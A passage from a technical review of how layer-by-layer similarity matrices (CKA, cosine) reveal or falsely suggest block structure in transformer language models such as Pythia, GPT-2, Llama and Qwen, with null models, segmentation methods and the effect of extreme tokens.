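Comparing models can also locate a difference that matters for behaviour. Brown and colleagues took 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same weights and performed almost equally on the usual test. On a harder test, in which the two sentences share most of their words, some did fairly well while others failed badly because they relied on the shared words. Brown and colleagues compared the ten best and the ten worst layer by layer, using only text from the usual test. Measured with CKA, the two groups differed mainly in the late layers.

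They checked this by stitching, which means running the lower layers of one model and then the upper layers of another. Joins in the early layers barely reduced accuracy. When the join was more than three quarters of the way up, accuracy fell if the two parts came from different groups, but hardly at all if they came from the same group. In this case, a change in CKA does coincide with a change in how well one model's upper layers can use the output of another's lower layers. However, the result concerns the same layer in different models, so it doesn't show whether two layers of one model are interchangeable.

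### GPT-2

The evidence for GPT-2 is more fragmentary. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* covers GPT-2 Small and two newer models, TinyLlama (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers). It used 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens each. For most prompts, it averaged the token vectors at each layer into one vector, then took the cosine similarity between the averaged vectors of adjacent layers.

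In GPT-2 the similarities are lowest in the first quarter of the layers and highest in the middle half, then fall to between 0.60 and 0.70 in the last quarter. The paper places the boundaries of its three phases at one quarter and three quarters of the number of layers, rounded down, and describes no procedure for finding them in the data. They appear to have been fixed in advance, in which case they would fall at the same relative depth in any model. The paper's summary lists three "phase transitions" for each model, although three phases have only two boundaries between them.

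Another measurement in the same paper suggests a different division. The path of the representation through the layers bends most sharply between layers 2 and 5 of GPT-2, a range that spans the supposed boundary at layer 3. According to the paper's discussion section, similarity drops sharply in this region, but in the results section most of the region falls within the stable middle phase.

The control with random embeddings runs the prompts through an untrained model of the same design. It rules out the architecture alone as the cause of the dips, but it can't show that there are three phases or where one ends. The paper's other check repeats the analysis with different ways of flattening the data into a picture. It doesn't test the cosines, which are calculated without any flattening.

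There is also reason for some caution about the numbers themselves. The caption to a graph of another finding gives a ratio of 6.5 "in mock data", where the text reports 5.6 for GPT-2. The study also collected its vectors with the Hugging Face software library, which returns GPT-2's last vector after the final normalisation and all the others before it, so part of any drop at the very end could come from where the vector was taken. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem in Pythia by measuring the stream before the final normalisation.

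Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, provide a more specific clue to a boundary in the 12-layer GPT-2. They ran the model on 2,000 Wikipedia sequences and, for each layer, fitted the linear map that best predicts the layer's output from its input. They then counted how many of the 768 possible directions each map uses appreciably. From the first layer to the last, the counts are 683, 740, 728, 323, 357, 384, 419, 468, 540, 628, 711 and 756.

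The count falls by more than half after the third layer, then rises at every later layer without another abrupt change. These figures support only one boundary, at a quarter of the depth, but Fu and colleagues divide the model into expansion, compression and specialisation phases. The boundary between the last two phases is a matter of choice. Their labels for individual layers, such as "Syntax Analysis", come from earlier studies rather than from these measurements.

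The size of the drop depends on the threshold for what counts as appreciable. Across the thresholds tested, the count for the fourth layer ranges from 64 to 507, while the counts for the first two layers stay near 763. The drop appears at every threshold, so it is probably not an artefact of the cutoff. But the vectors were recorded before they were added to the residual stream, so the result is not directly comparable with a heatmap of residual streams.

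### A comparison with GPT-2 Large

Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi (2026), in *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, offer an indirect view of a larger GPT-2. They built a model that passes the stream through one ordinary layer, then through the same five layers six times, and then through five more ordinary layers. For comparison, they trained a 36-layer GPT-2 Large from scratch on about 9.8 billion tokens, rather than using the model OpenAI released. They used CKA to compare the stream after each pass with every layer of GPT-2 Large.

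After the first pass, the stream was most similar to layer 2 of GPT-2 Large, with a score of 0.993. After each of the next five passes, it was most similar to layer 11, with scores that fell from 0.97 to 0.90, so the two models don't match along a diagonal. Layers beyond the 20th scored below 0.50 with every pass.

These numbers also say something about GPT-2 Large itself. Since CKA is a cosine, each score corresponds to an angle, and the angle between two layers can't be smaller than the difference between their angles to a third representation. After the second pass, the stream is at about 14 degrees to layer 11, because the cosine of 14 degrees is 0.97. It is at more than 60 degrees to any layer beyond the 20th. If all the scores come from the same tokens, the angle between layer 11 and such a layer must be more than 46 degrees, and so

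$$\mathrm{CKA}(\text{layer }11,\ \text{layer}>20)<\cos 46^\circ\approx 0.70.$$

GPT-2 Large therefore has no block of near-perfect similarity running from layer 11 past layer 20. The bound is consistent with either a sharp drop in similarity at a boundary or a gradual decline. GPT-2 Large was also trained on far less text than Pythia, which may affect the result.

In the recurrent model, the streams before and after the first pass have a CKA of 0.996. The streams after passes two to six have a CKA of at least 0.907 with one another, but only 0.33 to 0.65 with the earlier two. The matrix looks like two blocks, although every pass uses the same five layers with the same weights. A boundary between blocks can therefore arise because the input to a computation has changed, without any change in the weights.

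The model's predictions also improve more before the boundary than across it. Hegazy and colleagues measured the prediction error after each pass in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. The first pass reduced the error from 5.29 to 3.77, but CKA hardly changed, so judging by the heatmap alone, this pass would seem to do almost nothing. The second pass, which crosses the boundary, reduced the error from 3.77 to 3.14.

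### How the similarities develop during training

Pythia's saved snapshots make it possible to compare a layer with the same layer later in training. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) did this for five model sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It used linear CKA to compare what attention and the MLP add to the residual stream at each snapshot with what they add in the finished model.

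Larger models settled earlier in training. A fifth of the way through, the average score in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 0.8 for the MLP and 0.7 for attention, compared with about 0.5 in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models. Earlier layers approached their final state sooner than later ones in models of every size, but the larger models had a higher average because more of their later layers settled early.

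The data are compatible with the first block forming first, but they don't establish it. A layer can settle early without resembling its neighbours, and two layers can stay similar while both are changing. Diehl Martinez and colleagues also measured the additions rather than the running total. Computing the full layer similarity matrix at each snapshot would test the idea directly by showing when the boundaries appear.

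*Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* (2026) tracked the dominant directions in which each MLP's weights transform its input, in six models from four families. Early in training, these directions became aligned between neighbouring layers, starting near the output and spreading towards the input. The activations in Pythia, by contrast, settled from the input side. The two results are compatible, since layers can align with one another before they reach their final state.

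Afterwards, Pythia and BLOOM kept the alignment, while OLMo-2 and TinyLlama gradually lost it. The paper attributes the difference to the nonlinear function inside the MLP, which is GELU in Pythia and BLOOM and SwiGLU in OLMo-2 and TinyLlama. That is plausible, but the four families differ in many other ways, including their training data. Whatever the cause, a pattern in Pythia may not carry over to newer models, many of which use SwiGLU.

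Results from OLMo-2 also give some support to the idea that the lower layers settle first. Sakajo and colleagues linked each token to the most similar earlier token at every layer and measured how often small groups of linked tokens were consecutive in the text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the lower layers looked much the same at every training snapshot, while the middle layers differed between earlier and later snapshots. Links within groups of three tokens became noticeable earlier in training than links within groups of five.

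### Newer models

The same links provide a way to compare layers. Sakajo and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which have 32 and 28 layers, using multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. Each token except the first has one link, so a text of $n$ tokens has $n-1$ links at every layer. If two layers share $s$ of them, the similarity score is

$$-2(n-1-s),$$

which is 0 when all the links are the same. Apart from the scale, this is nearest-neighbour overlap with one neighbour per token, restricted to tokens that come earlier in the text.

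The heatmaps for both models have bright squares along the diagonal, which the paper calls islands. An ordinary nearest-neighbour score shows them too. Sorting the layers into three or four clusters gave consistent results from one text to another. This is better evidence than one heatmap judged by eye, because it shows that the grouping doesn't depend on a few texts. But the number of clusters is an input to the algorithm, which has to divide the layers somewhere, so it could also produce consistent clusters if similarity declined smoothly with the distance between layers.

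Which layers rank as most similar can depend heavily on the score used. In the same study, Sakajo and colleagues used ten Wikipedia samples to rank the layers of the instruction-trained versions by how little each one changes the representation. For Llama, the four layers that change it least are 24 to 27 by cosine similarity, and 24, 25, 26 and 31 by CKA. The two lists for Qwen don't overlap, with cosine similarity giving layers 15, 16 and 17, and CKA giving 4, 25 and 27.

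If the numbering starts at 0, as it usually does in these models' software, layers 31 and 27 are the last layers of Llama and Qwen. Each would then be among the layers in its model that are most similar, by CKA, to the layer before them. In Pythia-6.9B, the last layer is instead the one that differs from the others. The discrepancy could come from the models, the text or the exact point of recording, but these results don't show which.

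Fu and colleagues also present a full matrix of layer similarities and describe three blocks in it. They used a form of CKA that gives more weight to tokens that are close together. They studied GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B, a small DeepSeek model and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, but they don't say which of the four the matrix belongs to or at which layers the blocks end. They also write in the caption that similarity between consecutive layers peaks at the boundaries, whereas a boundary should produce a dip. Until these points are clarified, the matrix is weak evidence for three blocks in any particular model.

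### Where the studies agree

The most consistent result is a change near the bottom of the stack. It comes after two or three layers in Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters, and after three layers in GPT-2 when measured by the count of directions. Usama and Jung's grouping also separates layers 0 to 2 of Qwen2.5-7B from later layers. These studies used different texts and measures, so the agreement is unlikely to be an artifact of one method, though the same few unusual tokens could be affecting several of them.

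This early boundary varies less in number of layers than as a share of depth. It comes after three layers in both Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, which is 19% of the smaller model's depth but only 9% of the larger's. This fits badly with proposals that place the same stages at the same fractions of depth in every model. The sharp change in Pythia-410M comes slightly later, after four or five layers, but that result is from a different kind of measurement.

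There is much less agreement about the upper layers. Pythia-6.9B has a boundary just before its last layer, while Usama and Jung's grouping of Qwen2.5-7B has one at about two thirds of the depth. The three-quarter mark in the trajectory study comes from a formula. The middle is also uncertain, since Pythia-6.9B has a single block of 28 layers there, while layer 11 of GPT-2 Large is already rather different from the layers beyond the 20th.

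Researchers usually report three or four blocks, but this agreement is weaker than it seems because they 

chose the number in different ways. In one study they judged it by eye, in another they supplied it to a clustering algorithm, and in a third they fixed the boundaries by formula. The table gives each boundary as the share of layers below it, with a dash where the study's main text gives no layer numbers.

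| Model | Study | Measure | Blocks | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Lawson and colleagues | Autoencoder error on other layers | One sharp change | About 20% |
| Pythia-1B | Brown and colleagues | Linear CKA | First block of 3 layers | 19% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Brown and colleagues | Linear CKA | First block of 3 layers | 13% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Brown and colleagues | Linear CKA | First block of 2 layers | 6% |
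| Pythia-6.9B | Brown and colleagues | Linear CKA | 3 | 9% and 97% |
| GPT-2 Small | *Trajectory Geometry* | Cosine between neighbours | 3, set by formula | 25% and 75% |
| GPT-2 Small | Fu and colleagues | Directions used by each layer | One sharp change | 25% |
| Model not named | Fu and colleagues | CKA weighted towards close tokens | 3 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sakajo and colleagues | Shared links between tokens | 3 or 4 | – |
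| Qwen2.5 7B | Sakajo and colleagues | Shared links between tokens | 3 or 4 | – |

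## Deciding whether there are blocks and where they end

The residual stream is a running sum, so neighbouring layers would look similar even in a transformer without stages. A null model shows what the whole matrix of layer similarities would look like in that case.

### A null model

Suppose that each layer's addition is at right angles to everything before it and is $r$ times as long as the stream it joins. By Pythagoras' theorem, every layer lengthens the stream by the same factor:

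$$\lVert x_\ell\rVert^2=(1+r^2)\,\lVert x_{\ell-1}\rVert^2.$$

All later additions are at right angles to $x_\ell$, so its dot product with $x_{\ell+n}$ is just $\lVert x_\ell\rVert^2$. Dividing by the two lengths gives the cosine similarity between layers $n$ apart:

$$\cos(x_\ell,x_{\ell+n})=\frac{\lVert x_\ell\rVert}{\lVert x_{\ell+n}\rVert}=(1+r^2)^{-n/2}.$$

With $r=0.3$, this is 0.96 for adjacent layers, 0.81 for layers five apart and 0.65 for layers ten apart. The heatmap is a bright band that fades smoothly away from the diagonal, with no boundary.

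CKA also gives a band, but a narrower one. If the embedding and the additions all vary in the same way across tokens and are uncorrelated with one another, CKA is the square of the cosine, which is 0.92 for neighbouring layers and 0.42 for layers ten apart.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, derived a version in which all additions to the stream have the same length, so later ones are smaller relative to the stream. If the embedding is left out, the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$, with $i<j$, is $i/j$. Layers 1 and 2 then score 0.50, while layers 31 and 32 score 0.97. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, explain why an untrained model should behave roughly like this. Attention and the MLP receive normalised input, so at the start of training their outputs are about equally long in every layer,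 but the stream they are added to keeps growing.

The most consistent finding in the published matrices, rapid change near the bottom of the stack, is therefore partly to be expected even without stages. But the equal-length version gives layers 1 and 3 a CKA of only 0.33, so it doesn't explain a bright square over the first three layers.

### One large addition makes two blocks

If one layer has $r=2$ and the others stay at 0.3, the cosine between that layer's input and output drops from 0.96 to $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45. Similarity falls by more than half for every pair of layers on opposite sides of that layer and doesn't change for pairs on the same side. The heatmap now has two bright squares with a sharp edge between them, although every layer still performs the same operation, adding a vector at right angles to the stream.

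A boundary therefore marks a large change in the stream relative to its length. The layer may have started a new kind of processing, or it may have done its usual processing with a longer output. Fu and colleagues take the clear boundaries in their CKA matrix as confirmation that the phases are fundamentally different operations, but this model produces equally clear boundaries without any difference in operation.

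The model also suggests a check. Even if $r$ varies from layer to layer, similarities multiply along the stack:

$$\cos(x_i,x_k)=\cos(x_i,x_j)\cos(x_j,x_k)\qquad (i<j<k).$$

The whole matrix then follows from the entries beside the diagonal. If multiplying those entries for each token reproduces the measured matrix, its blocks show only that some layers change the stream more than others. A measured value above the product means that later layers partly reverse what earlier ones did, and a value below it means that successive layers keep turning the stream in the same direction. The $i/j$ formula for CKA is also a product of the entries beside the diagonal.

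### How close real models come

The best-known measurements of stream length are for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The 2023 blog post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes it almost five times as long. If the additions were at right angles to the stream, this rate would require $r=\sqrt{1.045^2-1}\approx0.30$, so the value used above is realistic.

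The assumption of right angles holds less well. According to the post, the outputs of attention and the MLP are far too short to produce the observed growth if they are uncorrelated with the stream, so they must point partly along it. For example, additions with $r=0.2$ and a cosine of 0.13 to the stream also give 4.5% growth, but neighbouring layers then have a similarity of 0.98, not 0.96. The null model therefore probably understates how similar neighbouring layers are in GPT-2 XL.

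The post's favoured explanation for the growth is that normalisation makes old information hard to erase but easy to outweigh with slightly longer vectors. But in some models from EleutherAI, the group that made Pythia, the stream gets shorter at some layers, which requires additions that point partly against it. If this happens at the last layer of Pythia-6.9B, it could help explain why that layer stands alone.

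The value of $r$ also varies within a model. Csordás, Manning and Potts measured each layer's addition to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. Relative to the stream, the additions were fairly consistent in length through the first half, shrank sharply around the middle and grew again in the last few layers. Their cosine with the stream was mostly positive for a short early run of layers, largely negative for the rest of the first half, and then positive. The smaller additions in the second half would by themselves make that part of a heatmap brighter, with a darker edge at the very end where the additions grow again.

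*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly orthogonal updates in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and divides each model into three phases. The findings are compatible, but the closer the updates are to orthogonal, the more nearly the similarity between layers depends on the updates' lengths alone.

Gahtan and colleagues tested the equal-length version on sixteen models, including five from the Pythia family. They averaged the token vectors of each of 10,000 passages, computed CKA between every pair of layers, and calculated an effective depth from each matrix, which simplifies to the reciprocal of the matrix's average entry. In the null model with $L$ layers, the average entry is $(L+1)/(2L)$, or just over one half. It was higher than this in fifteen of the sixteen trained models. The average was about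 0.70 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B, compared with 0.52 in the null model for both.

Adjusting the null model to the measured update lengths did not remove the difference. Adding the measured similarity between updates did, and the null model then predicted more similarity than the real models have. The updates are therefore correlated, in the sense that different layers arrange the passages in similar ways. The update vectors can still be at right angles to each other, because CKA ignores direction.

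These averages measure how bright a heatmap is overall, and a smooth band can have the same average as two squares. High similarity between neighbouring layers is also weak evidence of blocks. Gahtan and colleagues simulated 32 layers with unrelated updates and found an average CKA between neighbours of 0.91 to 0.9999, depending on the size of the updates. The values in the five trained Pythia models range from 0.86 to 0.95.

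At least in this measurement, the apparent rise of similarity with model size follows the number of layers more closely than the number of parameters. The average similarity between neighbouring layers falls from 0.94 in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, to 0.91 in Pythia-1B, which has 16, then rises to 0.95 in Pythia-1.4B, which has 24.

### Finding boundaries by eye

People place most published boundaries by looking at a heatmap. This works when the edge is as sharp as the one that $r=2$ produces, but the colour scale can make a smooth band look as if it has an edge. In the null model with $r=0.3$, the cosine is 0.81 between layers five apart and 0.77 between layers six apart. If the palette changes abruptly from yellow to green at 0.8, that drop of 0.04 looks like a boundary.

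Any six consecutive layers then form an entirely yellow square. The squares in the two corners stand out most because the plot's frame forms two of their sides. A reader could easily see an early block, a late block and something in between, even though the pattern is the same at every layer.

A line graph of the entries beside the diagonal avoids this problem. It is flat in the smooth model and has one deep dip in the model with the large addition. It is also better for finding boundaries than fixing them beforehand as fractions of the depth, which *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* appears to have done.

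### Max-cut segmentation

An algorithm can at least apply the same rule to every matrix. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, used one to find blocks in vision transformers, which process images. They call it a max-cut method. The user chooses the number of blocks, and the algorithm divides the layers into that many consecutive runs. Each run from layer $a$ to layer $b$, with $n=b-a+1$ layers, gets the score

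$$g(a,b)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{p=a}^{b}\sum_{q=a}^{b}S_{pq},$$

where $S_{pq}$ is the similarity between layers $p$ and $q$. This is the average brightness of the run's square, including the diagonal. The algorithm chooses the division with the highest total.

Checking every division quickly becomes slow, since there are about 20 million ways to cut 32 layers into ten runs. Dynamic programming avoids this by building on solutions to smaller problems. If $B(t,j)$ is the best total for dividing layers 1 to $j$ into $t$ runs, then

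$$B(t,j)=\max_i\,\big[B(t-1,i)+g(i+1,j)\big].$$

The algorithm tries each possible start for the last block, looks up the best division of the layers before it, and keeps the best combination. It records each choice so it can trace the boundaries back from the last layer. The result is always the true maximum for the chosen number of blocks.

The null model shows that this guarantees little. With six layers and $r=0.3$, the similarities at distances one to five are 0.958, 0.917, 0.879, 0.842 and 0.806. The table gives the total score for each way of cutting this similarity matrix in two, first with $r=0.3$ for every layer and then with $r=2$ for layer 4.

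| Cut after layer | Smooth model | Large addition at layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.935 | 1.705 |
| 2 | 1.927 | 1.744 |
| 3 | 1.926 | 1.926 |
| 4 | 1.927 | 1.744 |
| 5 | 1.935 | 1.705 |

In the second matrix, the algorithm finds the right boundary by a wide margin. In the smooth matrix, it cuts off either the first or the last layer, because a run of one layer is compared only with itself and so scores 1. These two cuts tie, but with equal-length additions and CKA, the algorithm cuts off the first layer, which gives a total of 1.68, compared with 1.60 for cutting off the last.

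An end layer isolated by max-cut segmentation is therefore weak evidence of a real boundary. If the method separated the last layer of Pythia-6.9B, that would not confirm what Brown and colleagues saw by eye, because a smooth fade in similarity could produce the same cut. Jacobs and colleagues allow for a minimum run length, but in the smooth six-layer model a minimum of two only moves the cut to two layers from an end. The best cut's margin over the next best is more informative. It is 0.18 in the matrix with a real boundary and 0.007 in the smooth one, counting the two end cuts as one.

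The score also ignores the similarity between blocks. Two squares with an average of 0.95 get the same total whether the region between them averages 0.94 or 0.30, so anyone who reports a boundary should also report the difference between the within-block and between-block averages.

Jacobs and colleagues got layers 1–7 and 8–12 when they split DINOv2-Base, a 12-layer vision transformer, into two blocks, and 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12 when they split it into three. If similarity faded steadily with distance between layers, the cut would not fall after layer 7, so the similarity matrix probably contains more than a smooth band. They also found that token vectors change direction abruptly at the boundaries. This isn't separate evidence, because they computed the matrix from cosine similarity, which falls exactly when the vectors change direction. They also rebuilt models from the blocks, which is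 a different kind of test.

### Community detection

Community detection treats the layers as points in a network, linked more strongly the more similar they are, and finds groups with strong links between their members. Unlike max-cut segmentation, it can group layers that are not consecutive.

Usama and Jung used spectral clustering. It computes the eigenvectors of $D-S$ that have the smallest eigenvalues above zero, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each layer's total similarity. It then groups layers that have similar values in these eigenvectors. If the groups consist of consecutive layers, that is a finding, because the calculation doesn't use the order of the layers.

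These eigenvectors are not evidence of blocks, because they can also divide the layers of a matrix that has none. For the smooth six-layer matrix, which has no blocks, the first eigenvector is approximately (1, 0.43, 0.13, −0.13, −0.43, −1). Dividing the layers by sign puts a boundary after layer 3, while max-cut segmentation puts it next to an end layer.

Usama and Jung report that, in the thirteen models they studied, early and late layers resemble each other more than they resemble the middle layers. In their detailed results for Qwen2.5-7B, there are six groups. One combines layers 0–2 with layers 25–27, and the other five are consecutive runs (3–6, 7–12, 13–17, 18–21 and 22–24). But their introduction groups layers 19–27 with the first three. The six groups also can't be the ones used to halve the model, because the method keeps one layer from each group and 14 layers remained.

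If early and late layers really resemble each other, that is evidence against the null model, in which the first and last layers are the least similar pair. Late layers would have to remove much of what the middle layers added. Usama and Jung attribute the resemblance to normalisation and the growing size of the residual stream, which they say push early and late layers into similar regions. But growth alone would make late layers less like early ones, because the newly added material outweighs the old. A few tokens whose activations are extreme only in the middle layers could also produce the pattern.

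The layers in the mixed group resemble each other but aren't equivalent. When Usama and Jung used the model's output matrix to read next-token predictions directly from each layer, accuracy ranged from 2% to 78%.

### How many blocks, and how stable

Both methods need the number of blocks in advance. Usama and Jung set it by how many layers they wanted to keep, which is sensible for compression but doesn't show how many blocks the model has. The max-cut score can't be used to find the number either, because it rises with almost every extra block and is highest when each layer is its own block.

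A better rule is to count another block only if it raises the total by more than it would in a smooth matrix. In the smooth six-layer model, going from one block to two raises the total by 1.013, and going from two to three raises it by 1.014. In the model with the large addition, the gains are 1.239 and 1.016. Only the first gain is clearly larger than in the smooth model, so there are two blocks. For a real model, the comparison matrix should have the same average similarity as the model's own matrix at each distance from the diagonal.

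The groups of layers depended little on the kind of text in the three models for which Usama and Jung tested this. They repeated their grouping with web text, encyclopedia articles, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was at least 0.84 in every comparison between web text and another kind of text.

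The blocks depend more on the similarity measure. In four of the thirteen models, a single group contained 46% to 58% of all layers under cosine similarity, while the largest group under CKA contained only 22% to 29%. For SmolLM3-3B, the figures were 58% and 25%. A boundary that appears under only one measure may still be real, but any report of it should name the measure.

Rerunning a clustering algorithm with a new random seed shows only whether the algorithm gives consistent results. To learn whether the blocks are typical of a kind of model or specific to one training run, researchers have to retrain the model with a new seed, so that it starts from different weights.

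Boundaries can also be stable when similarity fades smoothly across layers, and stability doesn't show that the model learned the blocks. Gahtan and colleagues tested seven architectures with random weights and found that the effective depth, as a share of the number of layers, had a standard deviation of at most 0.0002 across five seeds.

### Controls

A claim that training produced the blocks needs a comparison with the same architecture before training. Gahtan and colleagues compared nine models this way and concluded that trained and random weights give effective depths in the same low range. But they divided the effective depth by the number of layers, which makes the differences look small. Without that division, their figures imply an average CKA of 0.68 in trained Llama 3.1 8B and 0.89 with random weights. In Qwen3.5-2B, the averages are 0.93 after training and 0.66 with random weights.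 Training can evidently make layers more or less alike, so the control has to be the full CKA matrix rather than a single average.

Gahtan and colleagues' results on training snapshots of Pythia-1.4B imply that the average CKA between layers fell from about 0.93 after 2 billion tokens to 0.70 after 300 billion. Early in training, the layers were so similar overall that blocks would have been hard to distinguish.

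An untrained network isn't a perfect baseline, because its token vectors can collapse towards one another with depth, which raises similarity for a separate reason. A model trained on something else is a useful second baseline. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) fine-tuned transformers on control tasks. The CKA matrix of a model pre-trained on language had some block-like structure, while the matrix of a model trained from random weights had an almost even lattice. The architecture and the final task were therefore not enough to produce the blocks, although both patterns were judged by eye.

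Shuffling the tokens of each passage controls for meaning, because it keeps the same words but destroys the grammar and most of the sense. If the block boundaries stay where they were, they can't depend on how the model handles sentences, and are more likely to come from token identity, position or the growth of the residual stream. If the boundaries move or disappear, they depend on word order. Usama and Jung report neither this control nor one with untrained weights, and their four kinds of text can't replace shuffling because all four have meaningful word order. Blocks that survive shuffling could still be stages, because a model may run the same sequence of operations on nonsense.

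## Checking whether a few extreme tokens produce the blocks

A few very long token vectors can almost entirely determine CKA, so the blocks in a heatmap may describe only those tokens, while the other thousand follow a different pattern. This happened in the image networks where researchers first described block structure.

### The image-network case

In their 2020 paper, Nguyen and colleagues linked the blocks to a dominant direction, the layers' first principal component. This component explained most of the variance in every layer of a block, and when they removed it and recomputed CKA, the block almost disappeared. Blocks also appeared in networks without residual connections, so they don't depend on a running sum.

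As the first component's share of the variance approaches 1 in both layers, CKA approaches $\langle u^X_1,u^Y_1\rangle^2$, the squared cosine between that component's patterns across the images at the two layers. This component can dominate CKA even when its share isn't close to 1. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) points out that CKA squares the variances, so a component with ten times the variance of another has a hundred times the weight in the denominator.

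In their 2022 paper, Nguyen and colleagues showed that the first component was dominant because a few images lay extremely far out along it, rather than because all the images differed along it. Most images had small values on this component, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant datapoints were the same images throughout the block, and their activation vectors were long and pointed in similar directions.

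The team then left the most dominant images out of the comparison. Without the top 10%, the block disappeared in all three training runs of ResNet-164, a very deep image network. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The networks were unchanged, so the block depended on which images were used to compute the score.

The dominant images shared a simple feature that differed between runs, such as a blue background in one run and a white background in another. A plain blue image produced even longer vectors in the first network, but a plain white one did not. The blocks therefore reflected a real property of the data, but the random starting point affected which one. This explains why two runs could have similar-looking heatmaps even though CKA between their blocks was low. The dominant images could also change within one training run. In a 110-layer network trained for 300 passes through the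 data, the heatmap changed little after the 20th pass, but the set of dominant images kept changing until much later.

Nguyen and colleagues also removed the blocks by adding a penalty during training whenever the first component held more than 20% of a layer's variance. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ResNet-164 scored 94.5% with the penalty and 94.4% without it. On a harder set with 100 categories, a 224-layer network improved from 74.0% to 75.2%. These networks could therefore do their task equally well without blocks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the penalty may have had other effects, so the improvement doesn't show that blocks are harmful.

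### What one extreme token does to CKA

Suppose that two layers arrange their ordinary tokens in unrelated ways but have the same extreme token. The centred Gram matrix of each layer is then the sum of an ordinary part and a part due to the extreme token. Let the ordinary part have size 1, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and let the extreme part have size $s$. If the parts don't overlap, the ordinary parts contribute nothing to the numerator of CKA, and

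$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{1+s^2}\,\sqrt{1+s^2}}=\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

For $s=3$ this is 0.9. Without the extreme token it is 0.

The same token can create the edge of a block. If two layers arrange their ordinary tokens identically but the token is extreme in only one of them, CKA is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}},$$

or 0.32 for $s=3$. A token that becomes extreme after layer 3 and shrinks again at the last layer could thus produce a bright middle square with dark edges, even if nothing abrupt happened to the other tokens.

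*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) demonstrates the second effect. It compared a set of points with a copy in which 2% of the points were randomly perturbed. As the perturbations grew, CKA fell almost to zero, although the other 98% of the points were identical. The paper instead proposes scores based on the order of distances. The proportion of outliers limits how much these scores can change.

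A token doesn't have to be enormously long to have this effect. For example, a layer might have 1,023 ordinary tokens of length 1, spread evenly over 100 directions, and one token of length 20 at right angles to them. The extreme token accounts for 28% of the sum of squared lengths, but its dot product with itself is 400, while the Gram matrix of the ordinary tokens has a size of about 107. So $s$ is about 3.7, and plain CKA between two such layers that are otherwise unrelated is 0.94.

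### How far the unbiased estimator helps

If a single extreme token is at right angles to the others, its only large entry in the Gram matrix is on the diagonal. The unbiased estimator ignores the diagonal, so the token drops out of the estimate. Brown and colleagues used this estimator on one sequence at a time, so their matrix for Pythia-6.9B is partly protected against an extreme first token.

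The protection largely disappears when two extreme tokens share a direction. If $q$ tokens of length $m$ point the same way, their part of the Gram matrix has $q^2$ entries of size $m^2$. Only $q$ of these are on the diagonal. The unbiased estimator therefore keeps about

$$\frac{q(q-1)m^4}{q^2m^4}=\frac{q-1}{q}$$

of the squared size, which is nothing for one token, half for two and 90% for ten. The table gives the expected scores in the example above, with extreme tokens of length 20 and 1,024 tokens in total.

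| Extreme tokens | Plain CKA | Unbiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

This is why the estimator did not remove the blocks from the image networks, where both studies used it. In one batch of 128 images, Nguyen and colleagues found 14 dominant images for a wide network and 2 for ResNet-164, and even two are enough to produce the blocks if their vectors are long.

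A single extreme token can also affect the unbiased score if the ordinary tokens vary along its direction. The estimator keeps the dot products between the extreme token and the others because they are off the diagonal. Let $c_i$ and $c'_i$ be the components of ordinary token $i$ along the extreme token's direction at the two layers. As the extreme token's norm grows, unbiased CKA approaches the correlation between $c$ and $c'$, so it effectively compares one number per token instead of 4,096.

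If the ordinary tokens in the example vary as much along this direction as along any other, the extra term is about 0.8 times the squared size of the ordinary part for a token of length 20, and about 20 times for a token of length 100. The estimator therefore protects well against one moderately long token, but poorly against one hundreds of times longer than the rest.

### Extreme tokens in language models

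Language models also have extreme tokens, which are easier to predict than the dominant images. A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few coordinates of a few tokens' vectors, usually those of the first token in the text or of delimiters such as full stops. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that massive activations occur only in intermediate layers and that the affected coordinates spike together. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that very long token vectors appear abruptly at one layer and shrink suddenly after another. The growth and shrinkage of these vectors alone could therefore produce a block and its two boundaries.

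In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), the massive activations have values of around 3,000. They occur in coordinates 447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2, and in 130, 357 and 966 in the Pythia model tested. Their largest jump comes before the largest jump in attention to the first token, by two layers in GPT-2 and one layer in Pythia.

An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its content. Sinks and massive activations usually occur together because normalisation turns the extreme vector into a nearly constant input, which attention can easily pick out. But *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes earlier work in which a change to training suppressed massive activations while the sinks remained. The long vectors are what distort CKA, so a model can have a sink without that distortion.

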